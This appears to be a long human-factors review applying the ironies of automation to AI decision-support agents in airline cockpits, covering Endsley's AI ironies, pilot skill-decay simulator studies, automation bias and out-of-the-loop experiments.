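In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley (2023) argues that Bainbridge's ironies remain with AI as long as people have to correct the machine, however it produces its behaviour. She also describes five new ironies that AI adds, which she bases on earlier research; she reports no new experiment.

The first reason an agent might not escape the ironies is that AI is still not very intelligent. It does well when it has learned from many similar cases but worse in new situations, which is when people most need help. For example, if an agent that had learned from records of single failures faced a hydraulic failure combined with damage from volcanic ash, it might propose a plan that suits only the hydraulic failure.

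The second is that people understand a system less well as it becomes more intelligent and adaptive. They rely on a mental model, an idea of how the system works that lets them predict what it will do. Machine learning produces no clear rules from which to build one, and further learning can make an accurate mental model out of date. For example, an update might make an agent recommend diversions earlier in bad weather. A pilot who is used to the old version may take an early recommendation as a sign that something is seriously wrong. This problem would be smaller if the airline froze the software between updates and trained its pilots on each change.

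Endsley's third irony concerns how people compensate for a machine's weaknesses. People who realise they have lost track of a situation usually act cautiously and look for more information. But more capable AI reduces people's situation awareness, and they may not realise it. She cites her own meta-analysis of 37 studies, in which people's ratings of their situation awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures. On a long flight, a pilot might read an agent's tidy summaries of fuel and weather, feel well informed, and never check the forecast for the alternate airport.

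The fourth is that more intelligent AI is more obscure, so people find it harder to recognise its limits and biases and to know when to use it. Its advice also influences the people who are supposed to correct it, because they tend to start from a recommendation and look for evidence that supports it. Suppose an agent has learned mostly from airports with accurate runway reports. At an airport where the reports are often out of date, it may recommend a runway that is too slippery. The crew may start from that recommendation, check the runway's length and the wind, and find nothing wrong.

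Finally, natural language makes it harder to tell how far to trust the AI. People usually judge information by its source, its age and whether other data conflict with it, and a fluent answer can hide all three. An agent might use the same words to report that a runway is dry whether it has a five-minute-old observation or a three-hour-old forecast.

Some of Endsley's premises about weak AI no longer hold in general. She wrote that ChatGPT could only rephrase information in its database and predict likely next words, and she doubted that generative AI could solve new problems. AI systems have since proved long-open mathematical conjectures and completed large software projects. She also argued, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, that machine-learning systems lack the model of cause and effect needed to predict events. That claim is harder to defend for agents that plan long pieces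 of work and correct their own mistakes.

However, a computer can check a proof or test a program, while a crew has only minutes to check a diversion plan and cannot try it out first. Progress in mathematics therefore does not settle Endsley's other points, that weak AI invents facts, copes badly with noisy sensor data and does not recognise when a situation is beyond it.

Her other four ironies would not matter if the AI never made mistakes. As long as it makes some, improving it can make these ironies worse, because crews see fewer errors and so have less chance to learn where it goes wrong. Endsley had already made a similar claim about all automation, which she calls the automation conundrum: the more automation there is and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over.

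She recommends displays that show, as events unfold, what the AI has perceived, what it is trying to do, how confident it is and what it will do next. Pilots often have no time to study an explanation of each decision. Two meta-analyses that she cites found that such transparency improved situation awareness and reduced out-of-the-loop problems. But transparency may not help someone who is relying on the AI and looking elsewhere, so she also wants people to keep a meaningful part of the task.

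### What a machine team member would need

Calling an assistant an electronic crew member raises the question of what crew members do for each other. Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *Ten challenges for making automation a "team player" in joint human-agent activity*, name four requirements for people working together:

- They make a "Basic Compact", a usually unspoken agreement to work towards shared goals and to tell the others if they are going to stop.
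- They can predict one another's actions reasonably well.
- They can redirect one another when conditions or priorities change.
- They maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions that let them understand each other, and repair it when it starts to fail.

The ten challenges apply these requirements to machines. An agent has to enter into the compact, model what the others are trying to do, behave predictably and accept direction. It should make its own state and intentions obvious and interpret people's signals. It also has to negotiate goals, treat plans as open to revision, help direct attention to what matters, and limit the effort of coordination.

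Some of these conflict. An agent that adapts to each pilot's style becomes less predictable, which may make the pilot reluctant to adapt to it. Directing attention is difficult too. Klein and colleagues describe an autopilot that silently corrects for ice on one wing. They say the usual solution is an alarm at a fixed threshold, which tends to go off too early or too late. A good copilot judges from the situation when to mention the growing correction.

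Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, reduce the essentials to two: people must be able to see what the agent is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily. Suppose the agent handling the hydraulic failure proposes an airport with a long runway, but the captain prefers one with better medical facilities because a passenger is ill. The captain should be able to tell the agent to prioritize medical facilities and get a revised plan, without rejecting the first plan and starting again by hand.

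In 2004 Klein and colleagues saw no automation "today or on the horizon" that could enter fully into such a compact. They thought agents might one day join a team as a young child or a novice does, taking language literally and missing nuance. Language models seem to understand language better than that comparison implies. But an agent that can follow a conversation may still be unpredictable, and may not tell the crew when it can no longer do its part.

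### Later reviews of the ironies

Two reviews found Bainbridge's ironies still present about thirty years later. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues examined cases from three fields that depend on technology in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (2012). The technology had become faster and more reliable, but the ironies remained. They also found new ones in cloud computing, where cheap computing resources can make systems less dependable when developers bypass company procedures. Because they relied on published or reported cases, they could not tell how widespread the problems were.

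Strauch, a former US accident investigator, describes a cruise ship whose captain and staff captain set its navigation system for the wrong sea conditions. When the ship began to wander, they raised its steering limit to silence the alarms, which made the wandering worse. They then handed over to the second mate, who switched to manual steering without knowing about the settings and made the turns larger still. The ship leaned 24 degrees, injuring 298 people. Bainbridge had warned that an operator who takes over may set a process swinging in this way.

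Strauch adds other ironies, one of which is that automation can hide an operator's weaknesses. The captain of a turboprop that crashed near Columbus, Ohio, in 1994 had on two occasions failed a flight examination and then passed at the second attempt. He usually let the autopilot fly instrument approaches, but on this aircraft the pilot still had to control the speed. In cloud and light snow, he let the aircraft slow below its stalling speed. A cognitive agent could hide a pilot's poor planning in the same way.

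Designers also keep adding functions that operators do not need and that their training does not cover. Strauch expects the ironies to persist because developers cannot give credible assurance that a system is free of anomalies, so people will continue to demand a human operator. Yet he reports that accidents have become much rarer in aviation and other industries. In 1983, two or three major air transport accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States. He partly credits better equipment, procedures, oversight and training, so the trend cannot show how much automation contributed, but it does show that the ironies can persist while a system becomes safer.

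In *The ironies of human factors*, Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker criticise human factors itself, the field that studies how people work with technology. They argue that it treats variation in human performance as a fault to control, although systems work only because people vary what they do. They also reject the "substitution principle", the assumption that a machine can replace part of a person's work and leave everything else unchanged. In their example, anaesthetic teams had to reconfigure a new monitoring system before each heart operation to get a usable display, and came to call the result the "normal" screen. An agent whose designers had not foreseen such a workaround might treat it as a mistake.

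De Winter and Eisma (2024), in *Ergonomics & Human factors*, make a different criticism, that the discipline is fading. They point to the carmaker Tesla, which they say ignored the field's extensive research on the harmful effects of automation. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future*, reply that such failures often have more to do with weak US regulation than with the field. They add that companies under schedule pressure skip human factors work because they wrongly believe that skipping it is cheaper or faster.

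That reply is about the field's influence and does not address whether the field misunderstands human variability. Strauch's account is more relevant to Hollnagel and Dekker's complaint. If better procedures and training helped reduce accidents, they can do more good than harm, even if they work only because people adapt them.

### What would count as an escape

An agent escapes an irony if it removes the human task that produces it, or supports that task well enough that performance does not fall. The fair comparison is with equally trained crews working without the agent. Any new task that the agent creates, such as checking its plans, also counts. Applied to Bainbridge's six predictions, the definition gives six separate tests:

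1. **Design errors.** These come from the designer's work, so taking tasks away from the pilot cannot remove them. The agent would have to help crews recover from design errors, including its own, at least as well as they do now. Machine learning may make this harder, because some of the errors will lie in the training data.
2. **Harder residual tasks.** The agent removes the takeover if it can deal with the abnormal event all the way to landing. Otherwise it has to keep the aircraft stable and brief the pilots until they can perform as well as a crew that had been in control throughout. An agent that fails suddenly can do neither.
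3. **Lost skills.** The loss is harmless only if no flight will need the skill again, even after the agent fails. Otherwise the agent has to leave pilots enough practice, for instance by asking for their plan before it shows its own. If it always plans first, they may lose skill in planning as well as in flying.
4. **Poor monitoring.** An agent can watch fuel and engine readings without tiring, and comment on trends as Norman wanted. The pilots then have to monitor the agent. It escapes the irony only if the crew and agent together miss no more failures than the crew did before, including failures of the agent.
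5. **Judging the machine's decisions.** An agent that only provides information makes no decision for the pilots to judge. One that proposes plans has to give reasons that they can check in the time available, so that they accept its good plans and reject its bad ones.
6. **More training.** An agent could guide a pilot through a rare failure of some other system, which might reduce the training needed. It cannot do so when the agent is what has failed, and pilots will get less experience of that as it becomes more reliable.

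### Fewer failures and more missed recoveries

The earlier comparison of 100 takeovers with ten in a million flights can be put as a formula, which shows when an agent that fails some of these tests still makes flying safer:

Risk from failures needing takeover = failure rate × probability that the human fails to recover

Suppose that crews, with less practice, become three times as likely to mishandle the ten failures that remain:

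| | Existing system | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failures needing takeover, per million flights | 100 | 10 |
| Probability that the crew fails to recover | 5% | 15% |
| Failed recoveries, per million flights | 5 | 1.5 |

The risk is now 1/10 × 3 = 0.3 of what it was, a fall of 70 per cent. With the existing system, crews fail to recover from one failure in 20, so an agent that made failures more than 20 times rarer would reduce this risk even if crews never recovered.

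Endsley's automation conundrum implies that as automation fails less often, pilots become less likely to take over successfully when it does fail, but not how much less likely. The failures that remain may also be the hardest ones, which would make successful takeovers less likely even if pilots lost no skill. An experiment that measures only how well people take over cannot show whether the total risk has gone up or down, because that also depends on how often the automation fails.

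The formula also leaves out new types of failure. An agent can propose a dangerous plan even when every system on the aircraft is working. In the example, if crews followed such plans to an equally bad outcome four times in a million flights, the total would be 5.5, slightly worse than before.

Reports of takeovers also omit failures that nobody detects. An analyst who estimates the failure rate from these reports would count a system as more reliable when its crews stopped noticing its mistakes. Pilots may also take over from an agent that is working correctly and make the situation worse. Because an airline's whole fleet may run the same software, one fault could affect many aircraft on the same day, which an average per million flights does not show.

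Finally, the formula includes people's contribution only when they recover from a failure. Hollnagel and Dekker's argument suggests that much of what people contribute comes earlier, in small adjustments that keep a failure from developing. If an agent took over the work in which pilots make those adjustments, some of the failures they now prevent could occur.

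## Simulator studies of pilots' skills

Automation has done much of airline pilots' flying and navigating for decades, so if operators lose the skills they stop using, these pilots should have lost some of theirs. Researchers usually test this by switching off the automation in a simulator. Most pilots can still fly by hand, though less precisely if they rarely do so. They have more trouble with keeping track of their position and working out what has failed than with hand flying.

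Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer had already found this split between two kinds of skill in 1971. They trained pilots in instrument flying, had them stop flying for four months, and tested them again. The pilots' "hand-eye" skills, scanning the instruments and moving the controls, had lasted well, but their cognitive skills, such as remembering procedures and picturing the aircraft's position, had deteriorated significantly.

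### Flying a 747 without its automation

Working airline pilots fly all the time but leave much of the work to machines, which is a different kind of inactivity. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 volunteers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, 73% of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. Each spent about five hours on the experiment and flew into Memphis, which was new to most of them. A copilot working for the researchers did routine tasks on request but never pointed out a problem.

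To test hand-eye skills, the researchers had the pilots follow a programmed route in three conditions:

- **Autoflight:** the autopilot and autothrottle flew the aircraft.
- **Manual control:** the pilot moved the controls by following the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. The autothrottle managed the thrust.
- **Raw data:** the pilot had neither autopilot nor flight director, and set the thrust by reading the basic instruments.

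Casner and colleagues counted an error if a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or if a course needle reached the end of its scale. On the approach, these needles show the aircraft's position relative to two radio beams. The localiser marks the runway's centreline, and the glide slope marks the descent path. In a missed approach, the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away.

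| Phase and type of error | Autoflight | Manual control | Raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: course | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Arrival: speed | 4 of 48 (8%) | 11 of 48 (23%) | 7 of 48 (15%) |
| Arrival: altitude | 1 of 48 (2%) | 5 of 48 (10%) | 5 of 48 (10%) |
| Approach: localiser | Not flown | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 (6%) |
| Approach: glide slope | Not flown | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 (13%) |
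| Approach: speed | Not flown | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 (6%) |
| Approach: altitude | Not flown | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Missed approach: course | Not flown | 1 of 16 (6%) | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| Missed approach: speed | Not flown | 2 of 32 (6%) | 12 of 32 (38%) |
| Missed approach: altitude | Not flown | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 (6%) |

The only significant difference between conditions was in speed control during the missed approach, where the odds of an error were nine times as high with raw data. (The paper's text swaps the two conditions, but its table is clear.) Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots' hand-flying skills were rusty but largely intact. That is fairly impressive, since only two of the 16 pilots said they sometimes practised with both the autopilot and flight director off. But with so few pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in the other phases.

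The pilots did worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer. They used VOR stations, radio beacons that a pilot tunes in one after another, and none reported practising this to maintain the skill. All but one could still tune a station and set a course to it, but they made mistakes later, when they had to follow the chart and work out what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which to begin the missed approach, six flew the wrong heading after it, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four failed to begin a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without any of these errors.

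The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, and then caused three. Nearly every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but many did not follow it up:

- When one altimeter lagged, five pilots did not check the other altimeters, and all five left their assigned altitude. So did seven of the 11 who did check.
- When one heading indicator was wrong, only nine of the 16 diagnosed the problem, and six turned off their assigned heading.
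- When every airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots slowed until the stall warning shook the control column. Fourteen lowered the nose in response to the first warning, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots had at least four warnings, and one had 13.

Pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better. The researchers suggest that this training covers only a few familiar failures.

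### Wandering attention

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, about the flight more generally, or about something unrelated. On autopilot, their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 12% when they followed the flight director by hand and 7% on raw data. Mind-wandering had no significant link with errors in hand-flying, but pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (0.76).

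Casner and colleagues think that pilots keep their cognitive skills if they follow what the automation is doing, and lose them if they think about other things. The correlations fit this explanation, but the researchers asked pilots only about their thoughts during the experiment, not in the years before it. A pilot whose mind wandered that day may have made mistakes for that reason alone. The estimates are also imprecise because the study had only 16 pilots. The 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.8.

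The experiment shows what these pilots could and could not do, but not how much skill they had lost, because it had no earlier test of the same pilots and no comparison group who had spent their careers without automation. The error rates for hand-flying and navigation also cannot be directly compared as measures of skill, because one task may be harder than the other.

### Why other studies find that hand-flying fades

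Several studies are less reassuring about manual skill. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation and performed below the standard for a US airline transport pilot's certificate. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier work by Gillen in which pilots rated their skills more highly than their flying justified. It also cites a 1995 experiment by Veillette in which pilots used to automated aircraft strayed significantly further from the ideal flight path than pilots used to conventional ones.

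Haslbeck and colleagues compared pilots with very different amounts of practice. They chose 27 long-haul captains and 30 short-haul first officers at random from one European airline, which rostered them for the experiment. Random selection matters because pilots who volunteer for a test of hand-flying are probably better at it than most. Two of the captains, however, were volunteers who replaced sick colleagues. The captains had made an average of 3.4 landings in the past 30 days and the first officers 16.6.

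After a missed approach at Munich, the autopilot and flight director failed, and the pilots had to land on raw data. Licensing standards allow a deviation of one dot on the localiser and glide slope scales. Seven captains (26%) and two first officers (7%) exceeded this limit. With numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance, but the average errors are firmer evidence. The captains' combined measure of error was about two and a half times the first officers' on the localiser and more than twice theirs on the glide slope. These effects were large, with correlations between group and error of 0.73 and 0.74.

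But the captains were also 20 years older on average and flew the much heavier Airbus A340, while the first officers flew the A320. In their latest simulator sessions, the captains had mostly practised operational decisions and the first officers manual flying. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) partly addressed this problem by testing 126 randomly selected pilots in four equal groups: captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Fleet was the best predictor of performance, and long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice was a stronger predictor than total experience or time since flight school. Age or rank is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but long-haul and short-haul pilots also differ in their aircraft and schedules.

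Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, reached a similar conclusion with 66 Boeing 737 pilots. They flew an approach by hand in a crosswind with one engine shut down, and then a missed approach. An examiner rated the manual skills of 78% of the pilots as desirable and those of the other 22% as tolerable but notably weaker. A second examiner scored 16 of the flights and almost always agreed. Performance, including control of airspeed, depended significantly on how much hand-flying the pilots had done recently, and less on their longer-term experience. Pilots who fly well by hand may choose to do it more often, which could partly explain this link. The fleet comparison is less open to this objection, because long-haul pilots get few landings whatever their preference.

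These results conflict less with those of Casner and colleagues than the two teams' conclusions suggest. Casner's team checked whether pilots stayed within fairly wide limits, and counted a course error only when a needle reached the end of its scale. Haslbeck's team measured the size of every deviation and used a limit of one dot. A long-haul captain who strayed by a dot and a half could pass the first test but would fail the second. Casner's team also had no group of frequently practised pilots, so it could not have found the difference that Haslbeck's team found. Together, the studies suggest that lack of practice makes pilots' hand-flying less accurate well before it makes them unable to fly by hand.

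### How quickly skills fade and return

Working pilots have to keep flying, so researchers cannot test them before and after a long break. Wijlens, Zaal and Pool (2020) therefore used 38 novices, nearly all of them students at Delft University of Technology, in *Retention of Manual Control Skills in Multi-Axis Tracking Tasks*. The research was also meant to help astronauts keep their skills on long missions.

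The participants used a sidestick to keep a simulated airliner at constantly changing angles of pitch and roll. They trained for 100 runs of 90 seconds over four days. One group came back after six months, another after three and six, and the third after two, four and six.

By each group's first retest, the average error had risen since the end of training by 0.19 degrees in pitch (about 15%) and 0.58 degrees in roll (about 33%). These losses were statistically significant but small compared with what people had learned, since their errors had been three to four times as large when they started. People who had been away for six months were not significantly worse than those away for two. Wijlens and colleagues infer that skill drops quickly at first and then levels off, but they want a larger experiment to confirm this.

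Relearning was much faster than learning. The researchers fitted this curve to the errors:

Error after *i* runs = final error + (1 − F)^*i* × (starting error − final error)

The learning rate, F, for pitch in the six-month group was 0.065 in training and 0.226 at the retest. At these rates, people halved the gap between their current and final error about every ten runs when they first learned the task, and in fewer than three when they relearned it. Five practice runs restored performance after two months away but not after three, which modestly supports short, frequent refreshers.

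Wijlens and colleagues limit their findings to practised control movements. In the FAA-funded study *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024) tested the cognitive skills of 24 pilots of the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737. Eight were current, eight had last flown one of these aircraft 6 to 12 months earlier, and eight 12 to 24 months earlier. All flew seven scenarios on a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles, and 11 of the 16 who were not current returned five months later.

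Knowledge of the automation itself, such as how the flight management system interacts with the autopilot's modes, seemed to fade most. Skills in collecting and integrating information and in estimating also seemed vulnerable. Planning, prediction and communication held up better. Some weaknesses were unrelated to time away from flying. Half of the pilots, spread about equally across the groups, had difficulty programming and checking a holding pattern. The ranking of skills is tentative because each group had eight pilots and the analysis was largely qualitative. The study also measures the effect of not flying at all, not the effect of flying every week while a machine does the planning.

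### Skills lost and skills never learned

The 747 experiment cannot test Bainbridge's worry that later generations would never acquire manual control skills, because all its pilots had considerable training in raw-data flying and VOR navigation. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for pilots whose training emphasizes these skills less.

Most of these studies are cross-sectional, meaning that they test different people at one point in time. They can show that long-haul pilots fly less accurately than short-haul pilots, but not that any individual pilot got worse, because a weak pilot may have lost a skill or never had it. Random selection makes the sample more representative but does not solve this problem.

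A test of Bainbridge's worry about later generations would compare how new pilots and pilots at the same career stage ten or twenty years earlier performed on the same exercise. Haslbeck's first officers were about 30 years old and less than five years out of flight school, and they flew more accurately than the captains. So younger pilots at that airline, at least, had learned to fly by hand. The study did not test whether they could navigate without a map or diagnose a false altimeter reading.

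Refresher training may be enough for someone relearning a skill, as it was for the Delft students after two months, but someone who never had the skill needs the full course.

### Practice as a remedy

Airlines differ in how much hand-flying they allow. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin of non-binding advice, describes European policies that range from using full automation except during take-off and landing to disconnecting it whenever possible below a certain height. EASA encourages airlines to include hand-flying in training and, where feasible, on normal flights. It is more cautious than the FAA, and wants airlines to consider weather, traffic and workload carefully when deciding when pilots may practise.

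Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a trade-press article, reports a survey of 22 or 23 airlines (it gives both numbers). Sunjoo Advani, who runs a training consultancy, prepared the results with Kathy Abbott of the FAA and presented them. Thirty per cent of the airlines admitted that they knew little about how well their pilots could fly by hand, and 17% trained manual flying only in simulators. Respondents said that pilots avoided practice because flight-data monitoring might flag their deviations, and that less experienced pilots practised less than experienced ones. If this is common, the pilots who most need to learn manual flying have less chance to do so.

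The survey covered airline policy, as reported by managers, and did not test whether pilots at more permissive airlines fly better. The best evidence that practice on normal flights helps still comes from the comparison of fleets and Ebbatson's finding on recent hand-flying. Both groups had four simulator sessions a year, but these alone did not keep the long-haul captains at the first officers' level. The captains' latest sessions had concentrated on decision-making, however, so more hand-flying in the simulator might have narrowed the gap.

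The kind of practice also matters. Eleven of the 16 pilots in the 747 experiment at least sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on. Casner and colleagues think this probably does not keep instrument scanning sharp, because the flight director does the scanning. For navigation and diagnosis, they suggest practice in flight, in recurrent training or on computer-based simulators. They also suggest following the automation more actively, but doubt whether people can do this reliably with a system that seldom fails.

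Some recent proposals are more precise than the evidence allows. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, designs a training programme using an exponential model of forgetting:

R(t) = R(0) × e^(−λt)

R is the level of skill after *t* months without practice, and λ is the rate of forgetting. Leonidov credits Casner and colleagues with finding that cognitive skills fell by about 30% in four months, which would make λ about 0.09 and put pilots below the programme's 80% threshold after two and a half months. But Casner and colleagues tested each pilot on a single day and found no such rate. The 30% in their paper is the share of the variation in navigation errors associated with wandering thoughts, and the four months come from the 1971 experiment. In the model, skill also keeps falling towards zero, whereas the Delft students' performance seemed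 to level off. Regular practice may still be good advice, but nobody has yet measured how often airline pilots need to practise diagnosis or planning.

### Agents that diagnose and plan

None of these experiments involved a cognitive agent, so any conclusion about one is an inference. The flight management computer and the failure-warning system already do some of a pilot's navigation and diagnosis, and the 747 pilots struggled with these tasks when the researchers took the systems away. An agent would take over more of this work: deciding what a failure means, comparing airports and planning a diversion. If disuse explains the pilots' difficulties, such an agent would weaken the skills that crews need most when it fails, and would weaken them more than an autopilot weakens hand-flying skills.

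The effect may not be large. Lubold and colleagues found planning fairly resistant to time away, and pilots on ordinary flights may seldom have to plan a difficult diversion even now. An agent could therefore take away less practice than it seems to. It could also add practice by setting a diversion problem during a quiet cruise and commenting on the answer. But if Casner and colleagues are right about attention, a crew that receives good plans without having to follow the reasoning will benefit little from watching the agent work.

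An airline that introduced an agent could settle much of the question of whether pilots lose skill by testing their unaided diagnosis and planning beforehand and every year afterward, and comparing them with similar pilots who fly without the agent. The tests should include unfamiliar failures, since practice with familiar ones did not help the 747 pilots handle them. Until someone runs such a study, the closest evidence comes from other fields where people already use this kind of software. In medicine, for example, researchers have begun to look for the same loss of skill in doctors.

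## Experiments on monitoring and takeover

Pilots who have kept all their skills can still handle a failure badly if they notice it late or have lost track of what the aircraft is doing. Experiments have linked automation to three such problems. The first is complacency, which means checking automation less often than its possible failures require. The second is automation bias, which means relying on a machine's advice, or its silence, instead of checking other available information. The third, which Bainbridge had already described, is that operators who are out of the loop lack current knowledge of the process when they take over.

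### Complacency

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simple simulation on a personal computer. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants were supposed to catch. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed high or stayed low for some participants, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

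After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than people whose routine's reliability kept changing. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently regardless of how the reliability varied. The problem therefore differs from the one in Mackworth's vigilance test, where people only had to watch. Here they had other work, and they gave less attention to a routine that behaved consistently.

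The experiment counted missed failures but did not measure how often people checked the automation. Someone doing three tasks has good reason to check the automated one less often, and will sometimes miss a failure as a result. Whether that is complacency depends on how often the person should have checked, which a count of misses doesn't show. Complacent or not, pilots could miss an agent's failures in the same way, because engineers want the agent to be consistently reliable and the pilots will also be attending to radio calls, weather and fuel.

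Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency occurs in both novices and experts and that simple practice does not overcome it.

### Missing and false cues

Automation bias can cause two types of error. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the machine did not alert them to it. In a commission error, they follow a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

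*Automation*, a final report to NASA by Skitka, describes an experiment that compared how people responded to the same events with and without an automated aid. Eighty students kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

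The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The last figure for the group without the aid was calculated by subtracting the group's other figures from its total.

| | Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
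| Aid wrong | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

People with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for people without it. They followed nearly two-thirds of its wrong instructions. Only one person followed none of them, and 23% followed all six. On average, the students put the aid's reliability at announcing events at about 81%, when it was actually 94%, so blind faith does not explain these errors. But those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both types.

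The students still did better overall with the aid. It added about 0.13 correct responses for each event it got right, and cost about 0.52 for each one it got wrong. If *w* is the share of events it gets wrong, the gains and losses balance when:

0.13 × (1 − *w*) = 0.52 × *w*, so *w* = 0.2

On these figures, the aid would help as long as it was wrong about fewer than one event in five. This assumes that people would behave the same way with a more or less reliable aid, and that all errors are equally serious. In an aircraft, shutting down a healthy engine is much more serious than making a late radio call, so an agent could increase the number of correct decisions and still make the flight more dangerous.

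The aid also failed to free up attention. Students who had it were no better at tracking the target and found the work just as difficult. This weakens the hope that an agent would give pilots spare capacity to check the agent's work.

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported on 25 pilots of aircraft with computerised displays. The pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes gave a false cue or failed to give one. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes trials between Los Angeles and San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The experimenters reminded the pilots beforehand that an engine fire has five indicators besides the alerting system. Almost all the pilots still shut down an engine when the system falsely indicated a fire.

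Shutting down the engine is more reasonable than it sounds, because a real fire can get worse while the crew looks for confirmation, and an airliner can fly with one engine shut down. Pilots might have checked more if the false warning had been about something less urgent. Aviation Today also suggests that pilots may doubt themselves more than they trust the machine. Someone who has not been following events closely may assume that the computer has noticed something they missed.

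*Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) reports that the pilots later "remembered" several other signs of the fire and gave these as reasons for the shutdown, though none of the signs had been there. Mosier calls this phantom memory, and thinks experience may encourage it because experienced pilots tend to see what they expect. This is a problem for anyone who relies on interviews to find out whether crews check an agent's advice, since a pilot may sincerely remember a check that never happened.

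Pilots who felt more accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. However, an experimental attempt to make pilots accountable had no significant effect, so the link may exist only because careful pilots also feel responsible.

### Training and a second person

Skitka tested whether a second crew member would catch these errors, using 144 students who worked either alone or in pairs. The second person helped monitor the displays while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a copilot's other duties. Pairs did no better than individuals. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions.

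Telling people that they must verify every instruction, or displaying the word "Verify" beside it, did not help either. Explaining automation bias to them reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 under normal training to 2.59, but they still missed as many unannounced events. This may be because questioning an instruction is easier than continuing to watch for unannounced events.

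Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. But in Skitka's experiment, training did prevent about a third of the commission errors. The pairs in that experiment were students who had practised for five minutes, so we can infer little from them about a trained airline crew with set callouts. However, two-pilot crews in a related experiment at NASA also showed automation bias, so an airline cannot count on the pilot monitoring to catch every mistake an agent makes.

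### Out of the loop

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, studied what happens when automation fails. Participants chose routes with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. The researchers varied how much control participants had: the system left every decision to them, advised them, acted with their consent, acted unless they objected, or decided and acted alone. The system then failed, and participants had to make the decisions unaided.

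People with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, since people who work out a decision understand the situation better than people who watch a machine do it.

The task involved deciding rather than steering, so this experiment is more relevant to cognitive agents than most early research on automation. It also separates lack of awareness from loss of skill, because nobody loses the ability to choose a route in one laboratory session. A pilot who still practises diversion planning every month could have the same difficulty when the agent fails.

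Real failures add time pressure and conflicting information. In a later experiment that Mosier describes, pilots who found contradictory indications took longer to diagnose a problem and checked more of the evidence. When they had to hurry, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. A pilot who takes over from an agent may have to rebuild an understanding of the situation under these conditions.

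### The degree of automation

If the operator's control matters, the designer has to decide how much of the task to automate. In *What to Automate*, Taylor (2013) separates the type of automation, which is the mental work it supports, from its level, which is how control is divided between person and machine. The degree of automation combines the two. It rises as the machine goes from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and as it does more of the work at any of these stages.

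In the hydraulic failure example, an agent that calculates the landing distance at each airport is analysing information. If it recommends an airport, it is helping to select an action, and if it loads the route, it has begun to carry out that action. Many researchers expect each step to improve normal operation but make recovery from failure worse. The machine does more of the task well when it is working, but the operator takes less part and so has less of the knowledge needed to resume the task if the machine fails.

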